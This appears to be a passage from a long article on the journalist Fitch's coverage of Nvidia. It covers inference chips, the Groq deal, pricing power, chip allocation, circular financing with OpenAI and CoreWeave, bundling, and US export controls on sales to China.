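The Journal also raised the possibility that AI would change in ways that suit other hardware. The most important change so far is that inference takes up a growing share of computing, partly because an agent that works for hours may run a model thousands of times on one task.

Inference stresses a chip differently from training. A language model writes its answer in pieces of roughly a word each, and for each piece the chip has to read nearly all the model's numbers from memory. A model with 70 billion numbers, at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 can read about 3,350 gigabytes a second, so it can write at most 48 pieces a second for one user, however fast it calculates. Operators answer many users at once so that each reading of the memory serves all of them, which lowers the cost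 per answer but doesn't make any single answer faster.

Groq, a startup founded by former Google engineer Jonathan Ross, instead designed its first chips to keep the model in memory built into the processor. This memory is more than 20 times as fast, but each chip held only 230 megabytes, so the same 70-gigabyte model would need about 300 chips. That many chips would be expensive for serving one user, but they suit a service with many users who will pay for quick answers.

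In December 2025 Groq announced that Nvidia had licensed its inference technology and that Ross and other senior staff would join Nvidia. CNBC reported a price of about $20 billion. The license isn't exclusive and Groq continued as a separate company, but it had lost its founder to its main competitor. Nvidia is unlikely to have paid that much if its GPUs were the best chips for every kind of inference, so the Journal's report was right to take the threat seriously. The deal also showed that Nvidia could afford to bring in technology and staff where its own products were weak.

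Custom chips are probably most competitive in inference. An engineer training a new model changes the code constantly and wants flexible hardware with familiar software. A finished model runs the same calculations billions of times, so a company can justify months of work adapting it to an unfamiliar chip. That helps explain why Jalapeño and Google's chip of April 2026 are both for inference.

### Huang's strategy, Nvidia's share and a new chief

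Huang's response to competitors was to upgrade Nvidia's AI chips every year. He announced the schedule in June 2024, with Blackwell Ultra due in 2025 and Rubin in 2026, as Hetzner reported. A rival usually needs several years to design a chip, and by then it has to beat whatever Nvidia is selling. If Nvidia's chips improved by half each year, a competitor starting today would need about 3.4 times today's performance to match them in three years. The schedule is also risky for Nvidia, as Blackwell's delay had shown. Blackwell Ultra arrived in 2025, and Nvidia announced in January 2026 that Rubin was in full production.

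Nvidia also sells more of what goes into a data center than it used to. Networking equipment brought in $3.2 billion in the quarter reported in May 2024, or 14% of data center sales, according to Futuriom's *Can NVIDIA Keep Up with Itself?* (2024). Networking sales were up 242% from a year earlier. Huang was expanding into complete computers, software and services, partly to win companies and government agencies as customers and rely less on the four big buyers.

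He calls the result an "AI factory", a data center that turns electricity and data into AI output. The phrase appears in the title of Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls, AI Factories*. It's a sales term with a real argument behind it. In March 2024 Huang said that competitors' chips could be free and still not be cheap enough. If a data center costs $10 billion and Nvidia's chips are half of that, the same building with a rival's free chips would cost $5 billion. If those chips did only 40% of the work, the owner would need two and a half data centers to get the same output, at a cost of $12.5 billion. If they did 60% of the work, the same output would cost $8.3 billion, and Nvidia would lose the sale. Huang's claim therefore holds against weak competitors, but much less well against Google.

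Fortune calls Nvidia the market leader "by far", but its share depends on whether one counts sales or computing power. Analysts commonly put it at 80% or more of AI chip sales in 2024, while Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia supplied a little over 60% of the world's AI computing power. Both figures could be right. If buyers install 60 Nvidia chips at $40,000 each and 40 equally fast custom chips at $15,000 each, Nvidia has 60% of the computing power and 80% of the spending. The share of computing power better indicates whether AI developers have alternatives, and by that measure they already have quite a few.

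Colette Kress became Nvidia's interim chief executive when Huang resigned in November 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Who is Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim CEO?* (Newsday, 2026). Nvidia said that Huang had also left the board, that Kress would remain chief financial officer, and that the directors would consider candidates from inside and outside the company. The directors expect the product roadmap to continue without interruption. That is plausible for the next few years, because chips take so long to design that those Nvidia sells in 2027 will mostly result from decisions Huang made.

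## How the coverage described Nvidia's power over AI computing

Under Huang, Nvidia also began investing in its customers and competing with some of them. Fitch (2025) called the company "a new industry power broker" in *Nvidia Ruffles Tech Giants With Move Into Cloud Computing*, a column about the cloud business, which earns Amazon, Microsoft and Google large profits. Nvidia had launched its own cloud service, DGX Cloud, in 2023 and had invested in CoreWeave and Lambda, so the three big cloud companies were buying chips from a company that was helping their competitors.

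Fitch wrote that Nvidia's moves had "yet to make an enormous dent," but that a shift was easy to imagine if demand kept moving toward AI and Nvidia remained "the sector's principal arms dealer." Both conditions could fail, and his May 2024 appearance on The Wall Street Journal's podcast was also about threats to Nvidia. He mostly treats Nvidia's dominance as a business position that competitors, customers or a change in technology could erode.

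His choice of words in the 2025 column suggests the opposite. A power broker influences who else succeeds, while an arms dealer profits from a fight whoever wins it. Fitch also wrote that Nvidia had "nurtured" the small cloud companies, so he saw that it could change the market its customers compete in. Still, the harm he describes is to the profits of three very large companies. Bloomberg's *How the AI Boom Created the Most Valuable Monopolies in History* goes much further, putting Nvidia's share of AI accelerators at around 92% and treating its dominance as a monopoly.

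These descriptions are easier to judge by what Nvidia can do: set high prices, choose who gets scarce chips, finance its customers, and make it hard for them to switch to other systems.

### Setting prices

Nvidia can charge far more than its chips cost to make because most buyers don't think they can get anything as good elsewhere. Tully puts gross margins at just under 50% for AMD and 30% for Intel, while Nvidia's margin has been around 75%. At those margins, a product that costs $100 to make would sell for about $143 at Intel, $200 at AMD and $400 at Nvidia.

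Three customers, which analysts identified as Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, accounted for 52% of Nvidia's sales in one quarter of 2025, but they had not forced its prices down, as very large customers usually can. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, complained in Amazon's 2024 annual report that relying on one chip provider was "pricey" and promised that AI would get cheaper. A source told Tully that Nvidia fears ending up like the makers of central processors, selling ordinary hardware at ordinary margins.

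Competition should weaken this power most directly, because a buyer with a good alternative can refuse to pay Nvidia's prices. That had not happened by July 2026, when Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) still put Nvidia's margin at 75%. AMD and Google had won very large orders by then, but chips were in short supply, so Nvidia had little reason to charge less.

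No comment on Nvidia's pricing can be traced to Fitch with any confidence. The margins he analyzes in his 2026 column are TSMC's.

### Choosing who gets scarce chips

Because Nvidia didn't raise its prices enough to end the 2023 shortage, a buyer's place in the queue could matter more than the price.

Suppose two startups each order 10,000 GPUs for a training run that needs ten million GPU-hours, and Nvidia has only 12,000 to sell. If Nvidia sells each startup 6,000, both finish in about ten weeks. If Nvidia fills one startup's order, that startup finishes in six weeks, while the other has 2,000 GPUs and needs about thirty. The first can then release its model almost six months earlier, even though both paid the same price per chip.

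At a Goldman Sachs conference in September 2024, Huang said deliveries were "really emotional" for customers because they directly affected their revenue and competitiveness. "If we could fulfill everybody's needs, then the emotion would go away," Fortune quoted him as saying. The account is believable, though Nvidia benefits when people hear that its products are in such demand.

Nvidia could not allocate chips however it liked, because four customers had provided nearly half of its revenue in the latest quarter and it could hardly risk offending them. It also had little say over what happened to chips after a sale. Elon Musk, for example, risked angering Tesla's shareholders by diverting chips meant for Tesla's self-driving software to xAI.

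Huang expected supply to improve each quarter into early 2025. But TSMC still could not meet demand in October 2026, so Nvidia probably still had to choose among its customers two years after his remarks.

Fitch wrote more about who got Nvidia's chips than about how Nvidia allocated them. His November 2024 article on clusters reported how many chips Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had obtained, but it's not clear that he examined how Nvidia decided between them.

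### Financing customers and circular deals

The fullest account of Nvidia's investments is a Wall Street Journal report from March 2026. Low (2026) reproduces it in *Nvidia Is Using $5 Trillion Valuation To Further Dominate the AI Boom* and credits Berber Jin and colleagues rather than Fitch. Jin and colleagues call Nvidia the AI industry's "most powerful financier" and Huang its "kingmaker." Fitch had written about Nvidia's stakes in CoreWeave and Lambda nine months earlier.

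Jin and colleagues describe how Poolside, a startup building AI programmers, negotiated with both AMD and Nvidia in 2025. Each offered its newest chips along with an investment to help pay for them. AMD could offer $250 million, while Nvidia offered $500 million immediately and up to $1 billion if Poolside met fundraising targets. Poolside chose Nvidia and announced that it would use more than 40,000 of its GPUs in a Texas data center run by CoreWeave. Nvidia's larger investment could have won the deal even if AMD's chips were better value.

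Nvidia can also help a customer borrow. It promised CoreWeave up to $6.3 billion in case the company couldn't find enough users for its computing capacity. Tully quotes an analyst who compared this to cosigning a loan, because the lender takes less risk and CoreWeave can borrow more to buy more GPUs. In January 2026 Nvidia invested another $2 billion in CoreWeave. CoreWeave regularly gets Nvidia's new chips early.

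According to Jin and colleagues, Nvidia's investments don't explicitly require a company to spend the money on its chips. But people who had heard CoreWeave executives talk privately said the executives were reluctant to use other chips for fear of upsetting Nvidia. A CoreWeave spokeswoman disputed this and said customer demand and technical performance drove the company's choices. Both accounts could be partly true, since CoreWeave's customers often want Nvidia's GPUs.

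Axios' *Nvidia's $100B OpenAI investment fuels AI bubble fears* (2025) explains "circular" investing as giving money to big customers who then send it back. The plan that prompted the article works as an example. Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages. By Tully's figures, for each stage:

- Nvidia puts in $10 billion and receives OpenAI shares.
- OpenAI finds another $40 billion from investors, lenders or its own revenue.
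- About $30 billion of the total goes on Nvidia's chips, and the rest on buildings, power and other equipment.

At a 75% margin, the chips cost Nvidia $7.5 billion to make. It has spent $17.5 billion and received $30 billion, so it would be $12.5 billion ahead before its other expenses even if the OpenAI shares later became worthless.

This makes the deal look very safe for Nvidia, but the next stage depends on OpenAI finding another $40 billion. If it can't, Nvidia loses $30 billion of expected sales just as its OpenAI shares fall in value. An outsider also can't tell from the $30 billion of sales how much OpenAI would have bought without Nvidia's help.

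Circular deals can involve real demand. Tully distinguishes Nvidia's deals from those of Nortel and Lucent, which lent telecom companies money for equipment that piled up unused. AI developers, by contrast, were short of computing. It is much less certain whether they can eventually pay for it from revenue, without new money from investors.

Nvidia and OpenAI never turned the $100 billion plan into a binding agreement, according to pq-cybarg's online compilation of the deals, *The NVIDIA <-> OpenAI Circular-Funding Web*. Jin and colleagues report that Nvidia instead put $30 billion into a $110 billion OpenAI funding round.

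In August 2026, Nvidia went on to guarantee up to $105 billion for a data center campus that OpenAI will lease in Ohio. Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*, explains that Nvidia will support certain lease and power payments, and guarantee the value of parts of the finished site if OpenAI defaults. Nvidia may never have to pay, but if OpenAI did default, Nvidia would also lose one of its best customers. This time the deal explicitly makes Nvidia the only chip supplier for the first phase.

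Investors had already reacted badly in July to reports of a guarantee of as much as $250 billion. Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% during the day, and the cost of insuring its bonds against default rose sharply. Huang rejected the charge of circular financing and described the deal as a way to secure long-lived sites for Nvidia's systems, which OpenAI could upgrade with each new generation.

On a Journal podcast in June 2026, Fitch described the AI companies' deals as "circular" and concentrated, and hoped that the companies' stock-market filings would reveal more about them. Such filings could help a good deal, because a company that sells shares to the American public has to disclose important customers, major commitments and deals with its large shareholders. In the example above, that could show how much of the $30 billion came from Nvidia. The Ohio deal supports Fitch's point, because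 the press reported $250 billion and then "less than $120 billion" before Nvidia gave the $105 billion limit in a filing.

### Making systems hard to leave

Besides CUDA, customers may depend on Nvidia's networking equipment and complete racks, so leaving can mean replacing much more than the processor.

Daniel Hanley, a legal analyst at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Bloomberg that Nvidia's bundling steers buyers to its own hardware and squeezes out competitors. Bundling can do this even when a competitor's product is cheaper. In a hypothetical cluster, Nvidia charges $80 million for GPUs and $20 million for networking equipment, and a competitor offers equivalent networking equipment for $15 million. If Nvidia takes $10 million off for customers who buy both, its bundle costs $90 million, while its GPUs with the competitor's network cost $95 million.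 The competitor would have to charge less than $10 million to win the order.

The discount is invented. A buyer may prefer a complete system simply because the parts work well together. Judging Hanley's accusation would require knowing what Nvidia charges for the parts separately and whether it treats customers worse when they mix suppliers.

Nvidia also has an interest in which AI models people use. Jin and colleagues report that Nvidia warned investors that demand for its products could fall if open-source models ran on competitors' chips. It then invested about $800 million in Reflection, a startup developing open models, and its engineers are helping Reflection build a large GPU cluster. Anyone can use or modify an open model, but if its developers have tuned it for Nvidia's chips, it will probably be easiest to run on those chips.

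A 2024 article quoted by OODA Loop calls Nvidia's combination of software and chips a "walled garden" and says the company is highly unlikely to lose meaningful market share within a few years. OODA Loop doesn't name the writer, so the article may not reflect Fitch's opinion. Fitch's own "elephant in the room" remark shows that he thought Nvidia was hard to challenge, but not how much he attributed that to lock-in.

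### Export licenses and Fitch's views on AI risk

The US government can bar Nvidia from selling to a customer. The Taipei Times reported that in 2022 officials told the company to stop exporting the A100 and H100 to China because the Chinese military might use them. Nvidia developed weaker chips for China, but the government blocked two of those in October 2023, according to *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans* (Hetzner, 2023). In April 2025 it restricted another, the H20, which cost Nvidia $5.5 billion, according to *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* (Nellis and Freifeld). The Trump administration later licensed the H20 again, and in December 2025 it relaxed the rules for the more powerful H200, which officials now approve case by case, according to CSIS's *Export Controls*. By May 2026 about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy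 up to 75,000 H200s each, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. But according to a Reuters report carried as Aaj TV's *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026), none had received any, partly because Beijing wanted them to buy Chinese chips. Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had effectively fallen from about 95% to zero. In September, the research group C4ADS (2026) found that restricted chips still reached China by other routes, including through Southeast Asia. Congress was still investigating in early December, when Huang testified behind closed doors for more than four hours. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Jensen Huang's Capitol Hill Testimony* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna wanted to know whether Blackwell chips had reached China, and that Huang said under oath that Nvidia had complied with the export rules. Fitch covered chipmakers for much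 of this period, but it's unclear which of the Journal's reports on export licensing, if any, were his.

Fitch doesn't appear to have said publicly how dangerous he thinks advanced AI is, or whether governments should use their control over chips to regulate it. His traceable work is mostly about who makes money from AI computing and what could stop them. That work is consistent with almost any view on AI safety, so there is no good basis for guessing his.
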